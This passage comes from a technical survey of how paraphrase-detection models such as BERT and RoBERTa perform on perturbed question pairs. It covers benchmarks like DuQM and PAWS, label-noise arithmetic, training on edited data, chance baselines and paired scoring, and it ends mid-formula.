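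DuQM has 10,121 pairs, 72% of them non-paraphrases. It covers 32 kinds of change, grouped into 13 subcategories, in vocabulary, sentence structure and features of everyday usage such as misspellings. Zhu and colleagues trained six models on LCQMC, a large set of Chinese question pairs. The models scored 87.1% to 87.7% on LCQMC's own test data, but only 66.6% to 73.8% on DuQM.

| Change | Pairs | Correct answer | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
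|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym swap | 305 | Different | 50.6% | 65.0% | 91.7% |
| Negation plus antonym | 59 | Same | 29.9% | 39.0% | 40.7% |
| Changed number | 1,116 | Different | 83.2% | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Swap that changes the meaning | 497 | Different | 14.5% | 26.8% | 52.0% |
| Swap that keeps the meaning | 533 | Same | 97.3% | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| Inserted adverb | 302 | Different | 3.7% | 3.8% | 5.8% |

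BERT almost ignores word order. It labels nearly every swapped pair as a paraphrase, whether the swap keeps the meaning, as in eating fish with eggs, or changes it, as in flying from Beijing to Shanghai. RoBERTa-large correctly labels about half of the swaps that change the meaning as non-paraphrases, with little loss of accuracy on the others. It also does very well on antonyms, but poorly when a negation cancels the antonym out. The English RoBERTa had the same weakness in CheckList.

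Changed numbers are much easier here than in TextFlint's Quora test, where BERT scored 57%. The two tests differ in language, training data and how pairs were chosen, so the cause is unclear. LCQMC may contain more pairs that differ in a number.

The scores for inserted adverbs may reflect the labels more than the models. In one pair, the first question is why people burp and the second is why they "always" burp. All six models classified almost every such pair as paraphrases, possibly because LCQMC's annotators were more lenient about such additions than DuQM's.

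Zhu and colleagues also tested whether results on artificial edits carry over to natural text. They used TextFooler and PWWS, a similar program that replaces words with synonyms, to make test pairs that a model misclassified. Annotators then reviewed the output and produced a natural version of each test. The table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy with and without artificial edits in its training data.

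| Training data | PWWS, artificial | PWWS, natural | TextFooler, artificial | TextFooler, natural | DuQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCQMC | 58.1% | 81.5% | 57.1% | 87.8% | 73.8% |
| LCQMC and PWWS edits | 97.6% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 75.2% |
| LCQMC and TextFooler edits | 78.5% | 83.8% | 80.8% | 82.0% | 71.4% |

Before any extra training, the model scored 23 to 31 points higher on the natural versions, so much of its apparent weakness disappeared once people had reviewed the pairs. Training on artificial edits raised the artificial scores by 16 to 40 points but changed the natural ones by between −5.8 and +2.3. Each natural version has only 200 pairs and a margin of error of about 5 points, so most of those changes could be due to chance. Both programs replace words with synonyms, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on antonym swaps or changed numbers would improve the natural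 scores more.

### How wrong labels alter an accuracy gap

If 15% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that answers every pair correctly scores 85%. More generally, let *a* be a model's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels. With two possible answers, the model gains a mark when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong. If the model is equally accurate on correctly and wrongly labelled pairs, its score is

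*s* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

With *e* = 0.15, this gives:

| True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 29% |

A model with a true accuracy of 90% on both ordinary and edited pairs would therefore show a 12-point gap if only the edited pairs had wrong labels. Wrong labels also shrink the differences between models, so two models that are really 10 points apart appear 7 points apart.

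The DABERT study found that BERT scored 89.0% on ordinary QQP pairs and 48.58% on antonym swaps. Solving the formula for *a* gives

*a* = (*s* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*) = (0.4858 − 0.15) / 0.70 ≈ 0.48,

so wrong labels would hardly matter. But the formula's assumption is doubtful. Every label in that test is "different", so every mislabelled pair really means the same, and BERT may well recognise those pairs more often than it recognises antonyms. If it got all of them right, its true accuracy would be about 64%, and if it got all of them wrong, about 34%. The 40-point gap could therefore be anything from 25 to 55 points. For changed numbers, the 32-point gap could be anything from 17 to 47. Wrong labels at this rate cannot explain either gap completely.

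Wrong labels could explain a small drop in score much more easily than a large one. BERT, for example, lost only 5.6 points on back-translated pairs. Bad translations mostly make the labels of duplicates wrong, since two unrelated questions will rarely become equivalent by accident. Duplicates make up 37% of QQP, so wrong labels could account for the whole loss if translation had changed the meaning in about 15% of them. That is three times the share that PAWS's raters rejected for Wikipedia sentences, but translation systems did worse on Quora questions.

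Very high scores can also be suspicious. If 15% of the labels are wrong, any score above 85% must include answers that match wrong labels. RoBERTa-large reached 97.6% on PWWS edits after training on edits from the same program, but only 81.8% on the natural version. The model may have learned to reproduce the program's mistakes.

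## Training on perturbed pairs

If a model fails on reordered questions because its training data contained almost none, adding some should fix the problem. The most detailed evidence comes from PAWS.

### Adding PAWS to the Quora data

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP alone and then on QQP plus about 12,000 reordered Quora pairs. The table shows their results on the 677 Quora test pairs in PAWS. The last two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve. A model that ranked the pairs at random would score about 31%.

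| Model | Accuracy, QQP only | Accuracy, with PAWS | Area, QQP only | Area, with PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 29.0% | 30.0% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| BiLSTM | 34.8% | 57.6% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| ESIM | 38.9% | 66.5% | 26.9% | 48.1% |
| Decomposable attention | 33.3% | 67.4% | 26.3% | 51.1% |
| DIIN | 32.8% | 83.8% | 32.4% | 77.8% |
| BERT | 33.5% | 85.0% | 35.1% | 83.1% |

BERT's accuracy gap shrank from 57 points to 5.5. BiLSTM, ESIM and decomposable attention also made large gains in accuracy, but all three still scored below the roughly 69% that a program would get by always answering "different", so their areas under the curve are better evidence that they learned something.

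The result for decomposable attention is odd, because that model ignores word order. Perhaps the words alone give some clue to whether a swap matters. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) gives "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" as an example of duplicates in QQP. A model could learn that "vs" usually makes a swap harmless without using word order.

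BERT scored 90.5% on ordinary QQP pairs whether or not its training included the PAWS pairs, so the extra training did no general damage. The unchanged score could still hide a specific fault. Few QQP pairs have exactly the same words, so if BERT had switched from accepting such pairs to rejecting them all, its QQP accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.2 points. Its area under the curve of 83.1% on PAWS rules this out, because a model that rejected every pair could not rank the true paraphrases so well.

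BERT and DIIN needed thousands of examples. Their areas under the curve reached about 74% after 6,000 PAWS pairs and were still improving at 12,000. QQP itself has far fewer useful examples. Tu and colleagues counted 247 pairs that contain identical words but are not paraphrases. Longer training on QQP did little to help BERT learn from these pairs, and it still scored only 36.1% on PAWS after 20 passes through the data. Longer training on MNLI worked better, with BERT reaching 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work.

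HANS is easier to learn because all its sentences came from a few templates. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each set, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. The PAWS sentences were also longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 for HANS, and accuracy fell as length increased.

Pretrained models still need such examples. When Tu and colleagues deleted the MNLI training pairs that most clearly contradict the word-overlap rule, most pretrained models fell close to chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of random pairs had no such effect. BERT and RoBERTa seem to be good at learning from a few exceptions to the rule.

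### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this kind of experiment into a way to diagnose failures. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset, train it further on a small sample of the difficult examples, and then test it on both ordinary and difficult examples.

| Score on difficult examples | Score on original data | Likely cause of the failure |
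|---|---|---|
| Rises to close the gap | Stays the same | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Stays low | Stays the same | The model cannot handle them |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their mix of labels |

They applied the method to ESIM and decomposable attention, using five of Naik and colleagues' NLI tests. Two of these tests append a pointless phrase to the hypothesis, "and true is true" or "and false is not true". ESIM needed only 100 examples to close more than 90% of the gap on each, so its original failure is weak evidence about its ability. On misspelled sentences, the gap stayed open even for a version of ESIM that takes individual letters as input.

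On the number test, training on 100 examples closed ESIM's gap completely, but both models became much worse on ordinary MNLI pairs. A hundred examples are surely too few to teach a model arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules get more than 80% of the test right, mainly because "more than" and "less than" reveal the label. They report that 35% of the pairs have one of these phrases in the hypothesis and that 95% of those are neutral. Under Naik and colleagues' construction rules, the phrase in a neutral pair should be in the premise, so "hypothesis" may be a slip, but the phrase predicts the label equally well in either place.

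A closed gap can therefore mean that the model has replaced one shortcut with another. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar conflict between datasets in a task where a model checks statements against a table. Training RoBERTa on 100 to 300 edited examples improved its accuracy on edited tests and lowered it on the original ones.

By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, BERT failed on PAWS mostly because of the QQP training data, since the gap nearly closed and the QQP score did not drop. The bag-of-words model's score barely changed, which suggests that its design is the problem. Both conclusions agree with what is known about how the models work, but the PAWS experiment differs from inoculation in two important ways.

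Zhang and colleagues used 12,000 PAWS pairs, whereas ESIM had needed 100. The method doesn't define how many examples count as a small sample, and a researcher who stopped at a few hundred PAWS pairs might have concluded that BERT was at fault. Zhang and colleagues also mixed the new pairs with QQP from the start. A model that keeps training on ordinary questions is less likely to lose accuracy on them, so a conflict between the datasets would be harder to detect.

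The method is also uninformative when every difficult example has the same label. Liu and colleagues make this point about Naik and colleagues' antonym test, which contains only contradictions, and it applies equally to TextFlint's antonym and number tests for QQP. A few dozen examples could train a model to label every pair "different", which would ruin its QQP score whether or not it could distinguish "boy" from "girl". Mixing in pairs that keep their meaning, such as those with respelled numbers or substituted synonyms, would make the experiment informative.

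### From Wikipedia to Quora

Zhang and colleagues tested whether DIIN works on one kind of text after training on another, again using the area under the precision-recall curve. Random sorting would give about 31% on the Quora pairs and 44% on the Wikipedia pairs.

| Training data | Quora pairs | Wikipedia pairs |
|---|---|---|
| QQP only | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| QQP and PAWS Quora pairs | 77.8% | 70.5% |
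| QQP and PAWS Wikipedia pairs | 58.5% | 92.9% |
| The same, plus extra Wikipedia swaps | 70.6% | 93.5% |
| QQP and both parts of PAWS | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| All of these | 89.9% | 93.8% |

Training DIIN on Wikipedia pairs improved its performance on Quora by a little over half as much as training on Quora pairs did, although there were four times as many Wikipedia pairs. Transfer from Quora to Wikipedia was about as strong. DIIN must have learned something general about word order, along with a good deal that was specific to each source.

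Adding the extra Wikipedia swaps to the training data barely changed the Wikipedia score but raised the Quora score by 12 points. They probably helped because the Quora test also consists of sentences with swapped words, even though its subject matter is different.

### From one kind of edit to another

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied whether training on one type of edit helps a model handle other types. They used examples that people had minimally edited to reverse the label, sorted the edits by type, and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each NLI training set had 700 original and 700 edited examples, and the baseline used the same number of ordinary SNLI examples.

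| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: changed quantities | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced or inserted words raised scores on the same type of edit and lowered them on the other types shown. The largest drop was 14 points, on negation after training on inserted words. Some of the smaller drops could be noise, since scores often varied by 2 to 5 points between training runs. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because the category is broad enough to include many word replacements.

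Joshi and He explain the losses with a simple linear model. Suppose that an original example has label *y*, written as 1 or −1, and its edited copy has label −*y*. A feature *x* that the editor left alone has the same value in both, so its average product with the label is

(*xy* + *x*(−*y*)) / 2 = 0.

The feature now appears unrelated to the label, so the model gives it no weight. This is useful if the feature is a shortcut. But if every edit changes "eating" to "drinking" and none changes "two" to "three", the number also looks irrelevant, and the model learns to ignore it. Joshi and He prove that a model trained on such incomplete edits can do worse than one trained without any edits.

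These losses do not always occur. In a second experiment, on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about passages, training on examples with replaced words raised accuracy on examples with changed quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited, compared with half in the NLI experiment. The many unedited examples may have kept the model from discarding useful features. Joshi and He also found that training on a mixture of edit types generalised better to MNLI than training on the same amount of data with fewer types.

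None of their types is a reordering, so these results do not show whether PAWS helps a model with antonyms. It may not, because PAWS pairs that differ by a single word, such as "formed" and "founded", are usually paraphrases. A model could learn from them that changing one word seldom changes the meaning, which is wrong for swaps like "boy" and "girl". Testing BERT on TextFlint's antonym swaps before and after PAWS training would be an easy way to find out.

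Edited data may not be the best use of a budget. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited data improved generalisation no more than a similar amount of ordinary data, and that it could make models less robust on difficult tests. Joshi and He report that the human edits to SNLI strengthened the association between word overlap and entailment.

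### Training on a model's own errors

Shi and Huang generated edited pairs during training instead of collecting them in advance. About 10% of each batch consisted of pairs that their search program had modified to fool the current model. As the model improved, the program generated new pairs to fool it.

| Model | Modified QQP | Ordinary QQP | Modified MRPC | Ordinary MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
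| BiMPM | 11.1% → 21.4% | 88.1% → 88.9% | 1.7% → 36.9% | 73.4% → 73.2% |
| DIIN | 19.6% → 53.6% | 88.7% → 86.9% | 24.3% → 63.7% | 76.3% → 76.5% |
| BERT | 24.1% → 66.0% | 91.0% → 90.1% | 23.8% → 87.0% | 84.2% → 81.9% |

Training on modified pairs reduces overall accuracy on ordinary data only slightly, as Shi and Huang note, but BERT's accuracy on MRPC's real non-paraphrases fell from 66.4% to 55.2%. A slight gain on paraphrases partly offset this drop in the overall accuracy. The modified non-paraphrases are built from two unrelated sentences, whereas the sentences in MRPC's real non-paraphrases report on the same event. Training on the modified pairs may have made BERT rely on differences in topic, which real MRPC pairs rarely have.

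The same program made the training and test pairs, so these gains may not extend to other edits or to natural text, as the DuQM results on artificial edits suggest.

Nighojkar and Licato retrained their RoBERTa detector on pairs from the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task. They kept all rewordings of a given sentence together, in either the training set or the test set. Adding 3,746 human-written pairs doubled the detector's Matthews correlation on the test pairs, from 0.218 to 0.440.

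They also trained T5, a language model that generates text, to earn the same reward as the human workers. Adding about 138,000 of its pairs raised the correlation to 0.437, almost exactly as much as adding the human set, which was about 1/37 the size. Combining all the data gave 0.525. The workers' rewordings differed more from the originals than T5's did, which probably made each one more useful for training.

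An NLI model labeled both the training and test pairs, so some of the improvement could come from learning that model's mistakes.

### Random edits with the old label

It takes less work to edit sentences at random and assume that the label stays the same. In *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always*, Wang (2022) tried this on QQP by replacing words with synonyms and by inserting, deleting and swapping words. With 10,000 original training pairs, adding the edited pairs lowered the average accuracy of three small models from 65.4% to 63.4%. It began to help at around 150,000 original pairs, and with the full 260,000 it raised accuracy from 77.2% to 77.9%.

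Those models had no pretraining. *Linguistic Knowledge in Data Augmentation for Natural Language Processing* (Wang, 2021) included ERNIE-Gram, a pretrained model, in a similar experiment on Chinese questions. The random edits lowered its accuracy at every training size, from 84.2% to 82.5% on average.

Wrong labels are a likely cause. If the program swaps the two places in "flights from New York to Florida" and keeps the label "duplicate", it trains the model to ignore word order, the opposite of what it learns from PAWS. Wang also used a language model to select the most natural-sounding edits. This does not correct wrong labels, and it made no significant difference to accuracy.

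### Hard negatives for embeddings

Developers of embedding models use edited sentences as hard negatives, meaning wrong matches that look very much like the right one. NegCLIP, a 2023 model that matches images with captions, shows how these enter the training. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) gives its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For an image *v* with correct caption *t*, the part that matches images to captions is

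loss = −log [κ(*v*, *t*) / (Σⱼ κ(*v*, *t*ⱼ) + Σⱼ κ(*v*, *t̃*ⱼ))],

where κ is a positive similarity score, the *t*ⱼ are all the captions in the batch, and the *t̃*ⱼ are copies of them with words shuffled or swapped.

Suppose κ is 8 for the correct caption and totals 2 over the other original captions. Without shuffled copies, the loss is −log(8/10), or 0.22. If the shuffled copies add another 7, the loss becomes −log(8/17), or 0.75. The shuffled copy of the correct caption contains the same words, so the model can no longer get a low loss just by recognising them and has to lower that copy's score.

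The same method works with a sentence in place of the image. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) starts with 50,000 sentences and trains an encoder to place "I will go to school" close to "I will probably go to school" and far from "I will not go to school". This should make the encoder more sensitive to "not". But "I will probably go to school" does not entail "I will go to school", so under the strict definition of paraphrase, the training also pulls together two sentences that should stay apart.

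Automatic word swaps can produce hard negatives that mean the same thing as the original. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists several, including "a black and gray backpack" with the colours swapped and "top left corner" with "top" and "left" swapped. Training on these pairs teaches the model to separate two descriptions of the same thing.

An encoder trained on hard negatives also needs to be tested on pairs made in a different way. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) creates hard negatives from dictionary-style definitions, for example by changing "a sustained increase in prices" to "a sustained decrease in prices" or by inserting "not". It uses the same five rules for training and testing, so a high score shows that the encoder learned the edits those rules make, but not that it would notice a changed number.

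Cao's reweighting method does not require training the model on hard negatives. Weights learned from simple negations raised the eight general-purpose models' average accuracy on that task from 77.3% to 81.9%, but lowered their correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point. The method also improved embeddings built from large language models. With 200 examples of negation combined with antonyms, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct improved from 81.8% to 87.4% and SFR-Embedding-2_R from 58.5% to 71.5%.

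The original embeddings remain available, so a developer can apply the weights only where negation matters and leave them off for other tasks, such as searching for earlier fact-checks of a claim.

### DABERT's difference attention

Wang and colleagues changed the model instead of the training data. Their model, DABERT, adds a second kind of attention to BERT, intended to pick out where two sentences differ. In ordinary attention, each token *i* has a query vector qᵢ and each token *j* has a key vector kⱼ. Their score is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the scores for token *i* into positive weights that sum to 1, and the model uses these weights to average information from all the tokens.

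The new attention replaces the dot product with a subtraction. As printed in the paper, the score before scaling is

sᵢⱼ = Σₘ (qᵢₘ − kⱼₘ) = Qᵢ − Kⱼ,

where Qᵢ is the sum of the entries in the query and Kⱼ the sum of the entries in the key. Leaving aside a mask that can hide some positions, the softmax weight is

exp((Qᵢ − Kⱼ)/√d) / Σₗ exp((Qᵢ − Kₗ)/√d) = exp(−Kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(−Kₗ/√d).

The factor exp(Qᵢ/√d) appears in every term and cancels, so the weights do not depend on token *i*. Every token receives the same average, and the formula does not compare queries with keys. For example, a query of (1, 2) has a score of 0 with an identical key, but also with the very different key (3, 0), because the differences −2 and +2 cancel.

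Wang and colleagues may have meant the absolute difference, Σₘ |qᵢₘ − kⱼₘ|, since they write the score with the double bars that usually denote a distance. In the example, this gives 0 for the identical key and 4 for the other, so tokens unlike the query would get more weight. But "boy" and "girl" have similar representations, so unrelated words might get more weight than opposites unless training adjusted the queries and keys.

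The remaining added components combine the two kinds of attention. Each kind first guides the other. A gate, a learned number between 0 and 1, then sets how much of each to keep, and a final gate can filter out the combined result where it seems unhelpful.

| Test | BERT | DABERT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QQP | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Antonym swap | 48.58% | 60.43% |
| Number change | 56.96% | 62.76% |
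| Inserted adverbs | 86.32% | 87.50% |
| Irrelevant text | 85.48% | 85.48% |
| Back-translation | 83.42% | 87.49% |

DABERT gained 12 points on antonyms and 6 on numbers, and it lost no accuracy on the edits that should leave the answer unchanged. If it had simply become more likely to answer "different", some of those scores would probably have fallen. The gaps remain large, at 31 points for antonyms and 29 for numbers. Guessing "different" at the rate it appears in QQP's labels would still score slightly higher on both.

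It is unclear how much the difference attention contributed to these gains. When Wang and colleagues removed it, accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs fell from 91.3% to 89.8%, and removing the ordinary-attention channel from the same module lowered it to 89.5%. They did not run these comparisons on the antonym or number tests. If their code uses the formula as printed, the improvement on antonyms must come from something other than a word-by-word comparison of differences, such as the extra parameters or the gates.

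## What an accuracy gap shows

BERT's accuracy gap is 57 points on the Quora part of PAWS and 40 points on TextFlint's antonym swaps. To interpret such a gap, readers need to know how a program that ignored the sentences would score on the same pairs.

### What a constant answer scores

PAWS's Quora part has 677 evaluation pairs, of which 191 are paraphrases according to Peng and colleagues' count. Always answering "same" therefore scores 191/677, or 28.2%, and always answering "different" scores 71.8%. (The figure of 31% paraphrases that Zhang and colleagues give also counts the training pairs.)

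BERT's 33.5% accuracy means it got about 227 of the 677 pairs right. If it got all 191 paraphrases right, it got only about 36 of the 486 non-paraphrases right, or 7%. For every paraphrase it missed, it must have got one more non-paraphrase right.

A repeat of the experiment in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* gives enough information to work out the exact split. BERT's accuracy was 32.94%, which is 223 right answers and 454 wrong ones, and its F1 was 42.68%. If T is the number of paraphrases it recognised, then

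F1 = 2T / (2T + 454) = 0.4268,

so T is 169. BERT recognised 169 of 191 paraphrases and 54 of 486 non-paraphrases. In other words, it answered "same" to 88.5% of the paraphrases and 88.9% of the non-paraphrases. A program that ignored the questions and answered "same" 89% of the time would do just as well. The bag-of-words model in the same study had an accuracy of 28.21% and an F1 of 44.01%, exactly what always answering "same" gives.

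On the Wikipedia part of PAWS, 3,536 of the 8,000 test pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "different" scores 55.8%. Zhang and colleagues' bag-of-words model got exactly this score after training on other Wikipedia pairs. After training on QQP, it scored 29.0% on the Quora part, about what always answering "same" would score there. Since the model did about as well as a constant answer on both parts, the 27-point difference is no evidence that it handles Wikipedia sentences better.

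### Moving the cut-off

Classifiers such as BERT typically use a cut-off of 0.5. If every pair in a test is a non-paraphrase, accuracy is the share of pairs that score below the cut-off, so raising the cut-off far enough gives 100% accuracy without changing the model's scores.

In Wang and colleagues' study, BERT's accuracy on antonym swaps was 48.58%. A developer could probably raise it to 90% with a stricter cut-off for labelling pairs as duplicates, and the accuracy gap would disappear. Whether this would improve the model depends on how it scores real duplicates, which are outside the test. If most of them score above the new cut-off, BERT could already tell them from antonym swaps and the old cut-off was in the wrong place. If the stricter cut-off rejects most of them too, the model is less useful than before, even though the gap has closed.

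The same thing can happen on a test with both labels. Suppose a model's scores on PAWS are unrelated to the correct answers, and it answers "same" to a share q of the pairs. Its expected accuracy on the Quora part is

0.282q + 0.718(1 − q) = 0.718 − 0.436q.

With q at 95%, it scores 30%. If a stricter cut-off lowers q to 30%, its score rises to 59%, even though it still can't tell the two kinds of pair apart.

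The area under the precision-recall curve shows that a bad cut-off cannot explain BERT's result. The curve plots precision, the share of "same" answers that are correct, against recall, the share of paraphrases that the model finds. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains that, for random scores, the area equals the share of test pairs that are paraphrases. That share is 28.2% here, and BERT's area is only slightly higher, at 35.1%.

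Using the wrong chance level can reverse the conclusion. *BERTScore* (2019) lists Zhang and colleagues' figures in a table of areas under the ROC curve, where chance is always 50%, and concludes that models trained on QQP do worse than random guessing. With the correct chance level, BERT and DIIN (32.4%) score slightly above chance and decomposable attention (26.3%) slightly below.

BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are by matching their words using a pretrained model's vectors, without any training on paraphrases. Its area under the ROC curve on the same Quora pairs is about 69%, while CharacTER, which counts edits to characters, reaches 65%. Most of BERTScore's advantage over chance could therefore come from how much the wording changes, without any use of meaning. Its result may not show that pretrained models represent word order well enough for this task.

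The ranking problem is clearest when a sentence is paired with itself. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal* compared these identical pairs with PAWS pairs that have the same first sentence. BERT, trained on QQP, gave the PAWS pair a higher paraphrase score than the identical pair for 41.9% of the PAWS paraphrases and 43.2% of the non-paraphrases.

### Debiasing or a new bias

Changes to training can also shift a model's general tendency to answer "same". *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) studies three methods for making BERT rely less on word overlap. All three start with a weak model whose only inputs are how many words the sentences share and how similar their words are.

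During training, product of experts multiplies the weak model's probability for each answer by BERT's, then rescales the products to sum to 1. If the weak model gives the right answer 90% and BERT gives both answers 50%, the combination gives the right answer 90%. The training loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11, compared with 0.69 for BERT alone. Pairs that the weak model already gets right from word overlap therefore add little to the loss, and BERT learns mostly from the others. In a variant called learned-mixin, the model learns how much to use the weak model's answer.

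Utama and colleagues' own method, confidence regularization, keeps all the pairs but makes the training targets less certain. A BERT model trained in the normal way acts as a teacher. If it gives answer j the probability pⱼ, and the weak model gives the correct answer the probability β, the new target is

pⱼ^(1 − β) / Σₖ pₖ^(1 − β).

If the teacher is 95% confident about a pair and β is 0.8, the target falls to about 64%. The target hardly changes for pairs where the weak model is no help.

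| Model | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS paraphrases | PAWS non-paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4% | 92.5% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 91.9% | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Product of experts raises accuracy by 40 points on non-paraphrases but lowers it by 26 points on paraphrases and nearly 8 on ordinary duplicates. Much of the gain therefore comes from a stronger tendency to answer "different". If 28.2% of the pairs are paraphrases, overall accuracy rises from 34% to 56%, still far below the 71.8% that a model would get by always answering "different".

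The model may also be better at telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases. It labels 71% of paraphrases and 50% of non-paraphrases "same", a difference of 21 points, compared with 7 for BERT. But a model that assigns one label to nearly every pair can't show a large difference, so moving the cut-off could also explain some of the increase. The area under the precision-recall curve would help settle the question. Utama and colleagues themselves ask whether such methods improve understanding or merely bias models in other directions.

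A later experiment in the same paper has a similar problem. BERT trained on QQP and 2,500 PAWS pairs scored 71.63% on about 10,000 other PAWS pairs. This is more than double its usual score without PAWS training, but only about 3 points more than always answering "different". With confidence regularization, it reached 77.05%.

### Scoring the original and the edit together

A test can stop a general tendency from raising the score by giving credit only when a model gets both an original example and its edited version right. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) developed this into a general method in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a small group of examples close to one original test example, usually with different correct answers. A model is consistent on the set if it answers every example correctly. People who know the dataset well write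 the edits by hand, without checking what a model answers. Editing took one to three minutes per example for most of the paper's ten datasets.

None of the ten is a paraphrase dataset, but one result shows what the paired score adds. The phrase "with forks" belongs to "ate" in "We ate spaghetti with forks", but "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti" in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". Gardner and colleagues changed nouns in 150 sentences so that the phrase belonged to a different word. A parser got 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited sentences right. If its errors on the two were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460), but it did so only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues explain that the parser can almost never change its answer when the noun changes, so it tends to get one version right and the other wrong.

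For other tasks, the paired score is closer to the separate ones. BERT scored 93.8% on film reviews and 84.2% on reviews edited to reverse the opinion, and got both versions of a review right 77.8% of the time. Scores from contrast sets of different sizes are not comparable, because a model has more chances to make a mistake in a larger set.

In a paraphrase test, the two examples could be a respelled number and a changed number in the same question. Suppose two models judge both edits for 100 questions, such as "How much rice do I need for 3 people?", with these results:

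| Result for each question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both edits right | 60 | 40 |
| Only the respelling right | 10 | 30 |
| Only the changed number right | 10 | 30 |
| Both edits wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy on respellings | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy on changed numbers | 70% | 70% |
| Paired score | 60% | 40% |

The models have the same accuracy overall and on each kind of edit, but Model A's paired score is 20 points higher. Model B gives the same answer to both edits for 60 of the questions. Perhaps it answers "same" to anything about cooking and "different" to anything about travel. Whatever the cause, the number did not affect its answer for those questions.

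When the right answer is "same" for one item in each pair and "different" for the other, a program that gives every item one fixed answer gets a paired score of 0%. A program that ignores the edit and answers "same" with probability q gets both items right with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than 25%. Label errors also lower the paired score more than they lower ordinary accuracy. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect model has both answers marked right in only 81% of pairs.

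*NumPert* (2025) uses matched conditions of this kind in fact-checking. Some of its number edits make a true claim false and others leave the label unchanged, and it reports accuracy for each class separately. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) applies paired scoring to misogyny detection in mixed Hindi and English. Small, traditional models scored between 0.68 and 0.93 on its test, but their pair consistency was at most 0.82. A strong large language model with a suitable prompt reached the maximum score, so a capable model can still succeed on a test that uses paired scoring.

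The simplest label-preserving edit is to swap the two sentences. If A means the same as B, then B means the same as A, so nobody has to check the labels. In *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal*, BERT changed its answer for 3.7% of QQP pairs and 8.5% of MRPC pairs when the order was reversed. Training on both orders roughly halved the QQP figure. BERT also labelled 2.4% of pairs of identical QQP questions as non-duplicates, which a pure word-overlap rule would never do.

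Consistent answers are only useful if they are right. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 language models six versions of each multiple-choice question. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent (correlation −0.51), since some repeated a wrong answer whatever the wording. Among larger models, accuracy and consistency rose together (correlation 0.79).

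### Differences between training runs

One model's score may also depend on random choices in training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs, but their accuracy on HANS pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

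The ordinary test could not distinguish these models because few of its pairs depend on the roles of subject and object. On average, two models agreed on 93.1% of the ordinary labels, and all 100 got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right. A researcher who trained BERT only once could have concluded that it ignores these roles completely, or that it often uses them.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that such differences also occur in models trained on QQP. They took two trained models with weights A and B and tested mixtures

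αA + (1 − α)B,

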